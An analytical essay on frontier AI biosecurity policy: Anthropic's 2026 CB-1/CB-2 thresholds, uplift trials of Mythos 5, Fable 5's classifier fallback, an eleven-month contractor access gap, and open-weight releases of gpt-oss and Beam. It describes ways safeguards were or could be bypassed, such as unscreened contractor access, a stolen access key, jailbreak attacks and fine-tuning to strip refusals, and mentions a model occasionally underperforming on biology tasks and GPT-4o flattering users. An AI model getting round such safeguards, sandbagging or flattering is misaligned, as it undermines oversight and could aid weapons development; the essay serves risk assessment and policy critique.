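Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes the two thresholds that the system cards call CB-1 and CB-2.

A model has CB-1 capability if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use existing chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections with the same people in mind.

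CB-2 concerns new weapons whose consequences could be at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. With the model, a well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, would be able to go from design to deployment without recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

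For each threshold, the policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to apply itself and, separately, those it recommends to the whole industry.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own plan | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections, including classifiers, bug bounties and security controls | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats early |
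| Recommendation for all developers | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The same argument for well-resourced groups, which probably requires much stronger security for the model's weights |

Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It now says it can't commit on its own to the industry-wide list, because if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies may set the pace. As a result, Anthropic plans to widen its classifiers if a model crosses CB-2, but it has not promised security that could keep a state from stealing the model's weights.

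### Trials of the unsafeguarded model

Anthropic ran its red-teaming, two uplift trials and automated CB-1 tests on an earlier, helpful-only snapshot of the model. It did not directly compare this snapshot with the final version, but expected the two to be about equally capable. The snapshot sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on biology tasks, though Anthropic thought this was too rare to affect its conclusions. Anthropic used the final Mythos 5 for the automated CB-2 tests and an exercise on protecting a crop, where refusals did not limit the model's performance.

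| Exercise | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack scenarios | Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models | No control group described | Moderate to high uplift on most steps, but critical gaps in every plan |
| Novel chemical agents | Ten chemists with PhDs | Seven with the model, three with only the internet | Moderate uplift overall |
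| Protecting a crop from disease | Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in language models | Three teams with a plant-disease specialist, three without | Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team |

The uplift figures in the biology trial came from the teams' own reports. Outside experts also graded the plans, but Anthropic did not publish their scores. Anthropic called the participants non-experts, although every team included a biologist with a PhD. Including these biologists makes the trial less informative about CB-1, which concerns people with basic training, and more informative about CB-2, which concerns teams much like these.

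Anthropic described the uplift in the chemistry trial as significant, again without giving scores. The control group had three people, so a standard rank-based test would find a statistically significant difference only if almost everyone with the model outscored all three. Anthropic may have meant only that the difference was large.

Anthropic called the result of the crop exercise its strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2 capability. Teams had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams of generalists outperformed all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility, even though the specialists included two world-leading experts in the subject. Anthropic suggested that access to the model had made up for the difference in specialist knowledge.

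Generalists took the top two places, but six teams are too few to show that specialist knowledge made no difference. If it made none, this would happen one time in five, and it could easily happen even if specialists still had a modest advantage. Every team also used the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. Graders estimated that equivalent work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. Doing it in two eight-hour days would make the teams about 36 times faster, but that speedup depends on the graders' estimate.

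Expert red-teamers rated the model highly. Two biologists judged it as good as or better than a knowledgeable specialist, and several reviewers said it did work they would otherwise have sought from a consultant. Deloitte's panel found it more capable overall than Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's previous best model. But reviewers also found invented citations, arithmetic errors and overoptimistic plans. The model often identified a flaw that a reviewer had planted in a request, then carried out the request anyway.

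The automated tests were less useful. On the two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 against a limit of 0.80. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had scored higher on the first task, which Anthropic attributed to Mythos 5 giving shorter answers that skipped steps worth marks under the rubric. If a stronger model can lose marks by being concise, a score just below the limit is weak evidence of its capability. Mythos 5 also beat the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, with a score of 0.56, but several earlier models had too.

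For CB-2, Anthropic used two tests by the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, both with unpublished data that the model could not have seen in training. The first measured how well the model could predict and design RNA sequences. Fifty-seven people from the top of the US job market had attempted the same task, and Anthropic set one limit at the 75th percentile of their scores and another at the best score. On average, Mythos 5 exceeded the first limit but not the second, although one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any person's.

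The second test involved harmless viruses used in gene therapy. Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 had passed the test's limit, so Anthropic instead compared how the models handled potentially misleading training data. The other models did worse when given this data, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic took this as evidence that Mythos 5 had better scientific judgement.

### Significant uplift without substitution

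Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on a novel biological weapon and materially increase their chances of success. This is uplift, but the test for CB-2 is whether the model can do the job of a rare human expert.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team has a 2% chance of success on its own, 6% with the model and 20% with a world-leading specialist. A threshold for uplift compares 6% with 2%, and most people would call that tripling significant uplift. CB-2 in effect compares 6% with 20%, and because 6% is far lower, the model has not replaced the specialist.

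Anthropic gave two main reasons for thinking that Mythos 5 falls short. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced an idea that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement and tended to accept a user's framing and overlook how errors accumulate over a long project. Original ideas and strategic judgement are the abilities that would make a world-leading specialist valuable. Anthropic also had no experimental check on whether the model's biological designs would work.

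The company added two broader reasons: AI models often do worse in practice than on well-defined tests, and getting the best science out of them takes expertise in both the subject and language models. The first has some support from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, where models helped novices much less than computer-based tests had suggested. The second is weaker for this threat, since a team with millions of dollars could hire people with both kinds of expertise. Anthropic itself expected better software and prompting to fix some of the weaknesses its reviewers had found.

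The decision also reverses the burden of proof that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 "near the border" of CB-2 and called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Under the 2025 rule, such a model would probably have needed the protections for the higher threshold. Anthropic still applied the old rule to CB-1, treating Mythos 5 as having that capability unless there was compelling evidence that it didn't.

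### The new wording of CB-2

Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it published the Mythos 5 results. By then, the threshold for stronger attackers had gone through three versions.

| Date | What a model had to be able to do |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Substantially uplift the weapons development of state programmes with moderate resources |
| February 2026 | Significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, obtain and use novel weapons |
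| May 2026 | Functionally substitute for scarce human expertise |

The first two forms measure uplift, and the third measures substitution. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors closely matches the February wording. The company did not say whether the model would have crossed the threshold that applied before the change.

Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that the revision was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic called the new wording a clarification in the Opus 4.8 system card, published two days after the change. In its changelog, however, Anthropic used the word "revises".

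The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the change a weakening because the new threshold is strictly harder to cross. He disagreed that a shortage of top experts is the only barrier that counts. He argued that many smaller obstacles also make a novel weapon hard to develop, and that together they act as a layered defence. A well-funded state might succeed with only second-tier virologists, he wrote, and a model could be dangerous without helping at every stage. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, also concluded that the revision raises the threshold.

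There is a reasonable case for the new wording. Almost any good model significantly helps a scientist, if only by reading papers faster, so a threshold based on help could soon apply to every model on the market. Substitution is also easier to test, since researchers can compare generalists who have the model with specialists, as the crop exercise did. But these are reasons to replace the old threshold with a higher one, which is more than a "clarification". Anthropic could have kept both thresholds and reported that Mythos 5 crossed one of them.

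The change probably had little effect on Fable 5. Anthropic added new biology classifiers to it anyway, much as it plans to do under its policy for a model that crosses CB-2. The larger gap is in protection against theft. Anthropic conceded that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting the model's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were prioritizing this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. The industry-wide list recommends much stronger security once a model crosses CB-2, but Anthropic's own plan doesn't include it, so crossing the threshold would not have required the company to close this gap.

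The change may have a greater effect on trust in future thresholds. In a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) said he expects a developer to adjust its threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model is plainly risky but technically below it. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions. But he would like them to honour a threshold even when it seems unnecessary, because setting one in advance is meant to limit what a company can talk itself into under pressure to release.

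### What each version blocks

Anthropic used the same capability results to set the safeguards for both versions. It treated the model as dangerous to give to the general public but acceptable to give to people it had vetted.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone | Vetted partners in Project Glasswing, who defend critical software, with a separate programme for vetted biology users |
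| Cybersecurity | New classifiers pass requests to a weaker model | Restrictions lifted for partners |
| Advanced biology | New classifiers pass requests to a weaker model | Available to vetted users with beneficial projects |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 classifiers block requests | Classifiers, with controlled exemptions |

Fable 5's main new feature is its fallback. If a classifier detects a restricted topic in Anthropic's apps, the latest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user sees which model answered. Developers using Anthropic's API get a refusal with a reason by default, but can turn the fallback on. Fable 5 also has classifiers against distillation (training another model on its answers) and against work on building frontier AI models.

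When the classifiers catch a request, the user gets no more help than Opus 4.8 would have given. This is close to Clymer and colleagues' aim of making a strong model about as risky as a weaker one. But if the classifiers miss a request, the user gets the full capability of Mythos 5. The risk therefore depends on how hard the classifiers are to evade and how much help Opus 4.8 provides.

The fallback also becomes less protective with each stronger Opus release, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the most recent Opus model and Fable 5 users then get better answers on restricted topics. Anthropic therefore has to assess each new Opus model as a possible source of help with novel weapons, even if a more capable model is already on sale.

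Anthropic added the cybersecurity classifiers even though its Responsible Scaling Policy does not cover cyber capability, an omission that Mowshowitz called "more than a little nuts". Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of turning software flaws into working attacks, and slightly ahead of Mythos Preview. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers caught the test questions and triggered the fallback. This shows that the classifiers recognize ordinary cyber requests. Anthropic used its own red-teamers, a bounty programme and outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, to test whether the classifiers also withstand attackers. It concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

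Restricting Mythos 5 hinders defenders outside Project Glasswing. The Next Web reported that the project had found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. Companies that aren't in it have to look for flaws in their own software with a weaker model or apply for access.

Biologists are in a similar position. The original ASL-3 classifiers targeted help with known weapons, which few legitimate researchers need. Over-blocking is harder to avoid with the new classifiers because they restrict frontier research in biology, which is many scientists' ordinary work. Anthropic's strongest evidence of dangerous capability came from the crop exercise, a project to protect food supplies. A plant scientist with a similar project could find that much of the work goes to Opus instead of Fable 5.

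Mowshowitz described the classifiers as "draconian" and said they covered everything biological. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that it had put robustness and broad coverage first to launch Fable 5 sooner, and promised to make the classifiers more precise. When the classifiers flag a legitimate request, the fallback means that a researcher in the app at least gets an answer from Opus. Vetted access to Mythos 5 is the other remedy, but it works better for established laboratories than for someone whose work Anthropic can't easily check. The Next Web noted in August that Anthropic had since loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models.

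### Eleven months without classifiers

Two levels of safeguards work only if everyone who uses the less protected version has been through the right checks. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months the contractors who help train its models had not all been through these checks. These contractors talk to the models and rate their answers on what Anthropic calls human-feedback platforms.

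According to The Next Web, the disclosure was part of a Risk Report published on 14 August, the second in a series that the 2026 policy requires. Anthropic introduced its blocking classifiers in May 2025, but they did not screen any traffic on these platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic was never reviewed.

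Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors", the least skilled attackers its policy considers. Before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer with a vendor.

To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

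This is fairly reassuring about the 62 conversations, but less so about the 378 red-teaming ones. Even with a clean sample of 30, about 35 of the 378 could still be bad. An attacker would also have been easiest to miss there, since a red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous information. Anthropic had identified red-teaming as the likely way in. The length of the conversations doesn't settle much either, because the average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges over the period, enough to ask a long series of questions across many short conversations.

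In its 2025 case for its classifiers, Anthropic assumed that a universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. Contractors had access every day without needing a jailbreak. A person planning an attack will choose the easiest way to reach the model, so thousands of hours of red-teaming the public product provide very little evidence about the residual risk if another route has no classifiers. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the evasion time for a contractor was the time it took to get hired, with no further time needed to get past classifiers.

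The gap also shows a weakness in how the policy describes the routes it has to guard. For CB-1 and CB-2, the industry-wide list refers to misuse through a company's products and to theft of the weights. A contractor on a human-feedback platform fits neither well. The policy mentions internal tools with fewer restrictions, but only under its threshold for automating research. In May 2025 Anthropic had also excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people with unguarded access, and that only a few employees could steal a model. That same month, tens of thousands of contractors began to receive unguarded access.

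In a second incident involving the same kind of vendors, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of an outside tip in April 2026, and reported that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data.

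Anthropic corrected its first Risk Report, from February, which had not considered the human-feedback platforms. It raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that there are other gaps it does not know about. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and asks outside organizations that test models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of security practices. These measures deal with routes to the models other than the feedback platforms. A developer would need a complete list of such routes to show that its safeguards cover them all.

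### Later models and the August assessment

Anthropic has assessed several models partly by comparing them with a stronger one. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, says Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. For Opus 4.8, released in May, Anthropic relied on the finding that the new model was not more capable than its strongest model, and it skipped some manual testing.

In the LessWrong post on that system card, Mowshowitz questioned the shortcut because Opus 4.8 had scored higher than Mythos Preview on two of the chemical and biological tests and Anthropic had just rewritten the threshold. He accepted the conclusion but warned of double counting. A developer might hold back a strong model because it is too dangerous, then treat a slightly weaker one as safe because it adds little beyond the first. But the first model should not be part of the baseline if attackers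 can't use it.

The same problem could arise with Opus 5, released on 24 July. Anthropic compared it with Fable 5 and found that it was not more capable overall. Fable 5 is publicly available, so the comparison avoids the most obvious form of double counting. But Fable 5 passes restricted biology questions to an Opus model, so the public baseline for those questions is the previous Opus model, not the full capability of Fable 5. A developer would have to compare Opus 5 with the previous Opus model to find out how much it adds.

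In the August Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the revised CB-2 threshold. The report also covers Model 2, a somewhat more capable system than Mythos 5, which Anthropic uses internally and has no plans to release. The Next Web noted that Model 2 has not been through the full set of pre-release tests. If Mythos 5 is near the CB-2 threshold, a more capable model could be over it, and that model could be stolen even if Anthropic only uses it internally.

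Anthropic also estimated the risk from novel weapons. According to Mowshowitz, it gave a 1% to 10% chance that a given threat actor makes a serious attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. For one actor, these figures multiply to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade. Anthropic's overall range, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, is ten times higher at both ends, which would fit about ten such actors.

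Mowshowitz thought even the top of this range was too low. He considered accidental release more likely than Anthropic did, and argued that a large state that expected to succeed would be much more likely to try. He also noted that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. The Mythos 5 trials were meant to measure that help, but Anthropic's results were ratings such as "moderate", with no way to convert them into a change in the odds. Even the top of Anthropic's range, 1 in 50 per decade or about 0.2% a year, is a large risk for an event worse than COVID-19. Anthropic estimated that a 1% annual chance of a pandemic that damaging could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected losses, so 0.2% could still mean tens of billions.

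Evidence from actual misuse is limited so far. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic assessed uplift in these cases by how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an attacker's work. Fable 5 was available for less than three months of that period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

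## Open-weight releases, gpt-oss and Beam

Anthropic could put classifiers on Fable 5 and keep Mythos 5 for vetted partners because people reach both models through services it controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, because anyone can download the model, run it in private and retrain it. The developer therefore has to decide whether the model is safe enough to publish without any safeguards. OpenAI faced this decision with gpt-oss in August 2025, and Reflection AI, a company that builds open models, faced it with Beam in November 2026. Both companies argued that their model added little to what people could already download.

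### What release does to the safeguards

Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why people can remove the usual safeguards once a model's weights are released. Classifiers run outside the model, so a person with their own copy can leave them out. Refusal training is part of the model, but fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can undo it. Casper and colleagues think developers can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently laborious. People have already published thousands of open-weight text models retrained to stop refusing, so a novice can download one without doing any fine-tuning.

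In Clymer and colleagues' uplift model, releasing the weights reduces the time it takes to evade the safeguards to almost nothing. The residual risk of an open-weight model is therefore close to the marginal risk of its helpful-only version, and if the estimate of that marginal risk is wrong, there is no second layer of protection.

The error would also be permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot withdraw the larger gpt-oss model, which had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Attackers can apply training methods and software that did not exist when the developer ran its tests, so the estimate has to hold for years.

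### The argument from marginal risk

Most developers of open models defend a release by comparing it with what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out this argument in detail, comparing the risk of deliberate misuse from open models with the risk from closed models or older technology, such as web search. Some of these researchers had already recommended this comparison in a policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

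Their example is an open model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens. That sounds alarming until one notices that the same information is on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask for an analysis in six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences against it.
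4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. In their own preliminary analyses, open models added little risk in automatically finding software flaws but considerable risk in creating sexual images of people without their consent. Open image models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, and they saw no easy defence. Using the framework can therefore produce evidence for or against a release.

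For biology, Kapoor and colleagues cited the RAND trial and OpenAI's GPT-4 trial as finding that language models did not significantly increase access to dangerous information. Both trials were too small to rule out an important effect. The paper concluded only that research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk, but a developer can easily take that to mean there is no added risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework can't settle a release decision by itself. It doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits of openness, which they say include more independent research and less concentration of power, and it can't cover risks that nobody has thought of. It also lets the analyst choose the baseline, which for an open release might be the world as it is or the same model offered through a restricted service. They warn against assuming that the restricted service is safe,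 because its safeguards can fail too.

### Fine-tuning gpt-oss to estimate the worst case

Earlier developers of open models often reported how frequently the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker can modify that version. Working for OpenAI, they therefore modified gpt-oss as a capable attacker might and tested the result.

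OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first used OpenAI's own training methods to remove refusals from a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model. The resulting model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to solve cybersecurity challenges.

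They compared these versions with o3, using a helpful-only o3 for biology and, for cybersecurity, the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time. They also compared the biology version with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how in biology | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
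| Faulty laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting of experts' own protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional cybersecurity challenges | Lower | Not compared |

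Refusals can hide much of a model's ability. On the test with long written answers, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20%. On faulty protocols, however, the fine-tuned model stayed below the strong experts' score of 54%, even after training aimed at that weakness.

In the cybersecurity tests, the original model never refused, and extra training produced a gain small enough to be noise. Every model failed on the simulated computer networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching code offline, but would probably expose an attacker on a live system. They attributed the failures mostly to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and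 tools, which gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to overcome.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to openly available biological capability but did not significantly advance it. They also noted that the fine-tuned model was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its High threshold. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

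### How far the gpt-oss comparison goes

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but did not similarly train the other open models they compared it with, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models. gpt-oss may therefore add less to an attacker's capabilities than the scores suggest.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. o3 was below High, but if it was close to the threshold, being weaker than o3 leaves only a small margin. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025 partly because its earlier models were already "on the cusp". The next month it released weights that, after fine-tuning, performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI could defend both decisions, because the agent was a stronger system and gpt-oss had open competitors. But when uncertain, it chose caution for the agent and release for gpt-oss, even though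 it could not reverse a mistaken release of weights.

Wallace and colleagues also used the helpful-only o3 to represent what an attacker could get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. If evasion makes the answers worse, as it did in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4, this baseline overstates what the attacker could get. An attacker who could extract only half of o3's ability would gain from an open model as capable as o3, even though a comparison with this baseline would show no gain.

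The training may not have reached the worst case either. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data were limited, that their software tools were simple, and that an attacker might gain from teaching the model material OpenAI had filtered out. They found some evidence against the last possibility. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biological training data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability, and the two performed about equally well in biology. The filtering apparently had little effect, so restoring the data might have little effect too. Casper and colleagues cite other researchers who greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering, and suggest that the result depends on how developers filter the data. This matters for open models because an attacker can remove a refusal more easily than they can restore missing knowledge.

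The study had no human participants, so, like OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent, it did not measure uplift for a novice. This matters less for the narrower claim that gpt-oss was about as capable as models people could already download, because two models that score alike on a wide range of tests will probably help people to a similar degree.

### Beam and the Open Safety Framework

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) relies more heavily on comparison with other open models. Under its Open Safety Framework, the company rated Beam Limited for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. A Limited model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. In cybersecurity, a model is rated Critical if it contributes decisively to severe harm in a way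 that would have been impossible with a released open model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

For biology, the company compared Beam with 12 open-weight models, including gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Glimmer.

| Test | Beam's score | Rank among 13 models | Human experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology questions | 48.5% | 8th | 33% |
| Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 8th | 14% |
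| Virology questions without images | 52% | Joint 3rd | 21.1% |
| Questions on human pathogens | 61% | 1st | 31% |
| Two multi-step computer tasks | 82.1% and 27.9% | 11th on both | Not given |

These results mostly support the claim that Beam is typical of the group. It came first on human pathogens, but its lead of 0.3 points over GLM-5.2 is too small to mean much on 100 questions. In chemistry it scored 62.4%, near the bottom of a range from 58.6% to 78.2%. In cybersecurity it solved more challenges than the Western open models but fewer than the leading open models overall. Irregular, a firm that tests models' cyber capabilities, found that Beam succeeded on 43% to 60% of single-skill tasks and completed none of the long scenarios. Irregular judged that the tested version did not materially change the threat.

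But a model's rank is only as reassuring as the models it is compared with. On the pathogen questions, all 13 models beat the experts, and the weakest scored 48.3%. On virology, Beam scored 52%, more than double the experts' score, which is the kind of limit Anthropic had used in 2025. Beam's result still counts as unremarkable because other open models score as high.

Scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run and fine-tune. Wallace and colleagues had warned that this could make one model riskier than another with the same scores. Reflection AI advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computation to run than many models of its class, and recommends it as a base for fine-tuning. An attacker with a small budget might gain from a cheaper model even if it provided no new knowledge.

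### Twenty people and one high score

Reflection AI also ran a small trial with 20 participants who had no background in science or engineering and no education beyond undergraduate level. Each had five hours to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus, relying only on an assigned model, and nobody did any laboratory work. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and neither group knew which model it had. Nemesys Insights, the firm behind Amazon's trial, helped build a rubric with 14 weighted items, and an expert graded the plans.

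| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |

One participant with Kimi K3 accounts for almost all of the gap between the means. This person scored 56, about 85% of the group's total, and without them the group's mean would be about 1.1. Reflection AI acknowledged the outlier and the lack of statistical significance, but still saw slight evidence that Beam was safer than Kimi K3.

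The trial could hardly have shown that Beam was less safe than Kimi K3. Two people with Kimi K3 scored above zero, so eight of the ten people with Beam would have had to do the same for the difference to be statistically significant. Nobody with Beam scored highly, but with only ten people, the true rate of high scores could still be about one in four.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift in biology. The trial can't support this because it had no group with only the internet, so it did not measure uplift. One result also suggests the opposite, as a person without scientific training scored 56 points in five hours with a model that anyone can download. This may have been luck, unusual talent or a quirk of the rubric, but if one novice in ten can do the same, the median of zero is weak evidence that the risk is low. Threat assessors should examine that person's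 result at least as closely as those of the eight who scored zero.

Even if the difference between the groups is real and Beam helps novices less than Kimi K3, this would be useful evidence of low marginal risk only if the difference came from Beam's lack of ability. It could have come from refusals instead.

### Refusals left on

Reflection AI's account of its safety tests does not mention any version of Beam with the refusals removed. The company tested whether people could talk Beam out of refusing, using 1,500 hours of outside red-teaming and an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan that tried each scenario up to 200 times. The attacker eventually succeeded in fewer than half of the biological scenarios. These tests measure how well the safeguards resist clever requests, but a person with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

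Refusals probably had little effect on most of the capability scores. Beam refused 4.9% of the advanced research problems, and leaving those out raises its score only from 37.9% to 39.8%. It refused no attempts at one of the two computer tasks. The chemistry test checked which of four options the model gave the highest probability, so it did not depend on written answers. These results are a reasonable guide to a retrained Beam's knowledge, but the questions mostly avoid material a model would refuse to discuss.

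Refusals are more likely to have affected the human trial, since it asked participants for exactly that sort of material. On a separate set of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6%, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. Reflection AI does not report how often either model refused a participant during the trial, so a mean of 0.4 could reflect either Beam's lack of knowledge or its refusals. If refusals were the cause, the result would hold only until someone retrained the model, as with the released gpt-oss and its score of zero.

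Without a helpful-only test, the Limited rating for biology depends on the benchmark ranks and an assumption that retraining would not move Beam far ahead of similar models. This assumption is plausible because Wallace and colleagues found no dramatic gain when they fine-tuned gpt-oss, and because attackers can retrain the competing models too. But OpenAI tested the assumption, and Reflection AI's account does not show that it did the same. There are thousands of retrained open models, which suggests that a developer can easily remove refusals. Reflection AI could then repeat the trial with retrained versions of both models and a third group that had only the internet.

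Reflection AI says it filtered duplicates, personal data and sexual content from Beam's general training data, and that it excluded practical material on cyberattacks. It left more specific filters for individual harms to future models. In biology, Beam's main built-in protection therefore seems to be its refusal training, which users can undo.

The same caution applies to Muse Glimmer, the open-weight model Meta released in August 2026. In Reflection AI's tests, it refused 77.1% of the high-risk biology requests, the highest rate of the 13 models. It was also the most likely to refuse or redirect harmful requests about biological weapons in a second set of conversations, doing so 87.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for Beam and 63.0% for Kimi K3. These figures describe the model as Meta published it. A refusal test isn't designed to measure how much uplift the model gives once someone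 has removed its refusals.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) criticized Meta for releasing its most advanced open models that year without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publish one.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose both developers had measured everything perfectly. They would still have had to choose a baseline, and the choice could decide the outcome.

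A moving baseline compares each model with the best that is already available. Let *p*₀ be the chance that a novice succeeds with the tools of 2023, and *p*ₖ the chance after the *k*th open release. If a developer may release a model whenever it adds no more than *d*, then each step satisfies

*p*ₖ − *p*ₖ₋₁ ≤ *d*.

Adding up *n* steps gives only

*p*ₙ − *p*₀ ≤ *n* × *d*,

so the permitted total keeps growing with the number of releases. If novices start with a 1% chance and each of ten models adds 1.5 percentage points, they end with a 16% chance. Every developer would have passed a limit of two points, and none would have had to justify the increase of 15. Ratios add up even faster. Four releases that each raise the chance by 30% multiply it by almost 2.9, slightly more than the 2.8-fold uplift that Anthropic called acceptable for Opus 4.

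When tests are weak, the increase from one release to the next can exceed the stated limit without being detected. Ten trials in a row, each as small as Reflection AI's, could all show no material change while the true chance of success rose several times over. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could reach High or Critical capability without any single clear jump.

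A fixed baseline avoids the problem by comparing every model with the same starting point, as Anthropic does with the tools of 2023. In the example, the tenth model would show an uplift of 15 points. But suppose an eleventh developer has a model that also gives novices a 16% chance. Its uplift would also be 15 points, even though an attacker could get the same help from models that other developers have released. Keeping the eleventh model private would not prevent any attacks, and it would deny researchers and businesses the benefits of another open model.

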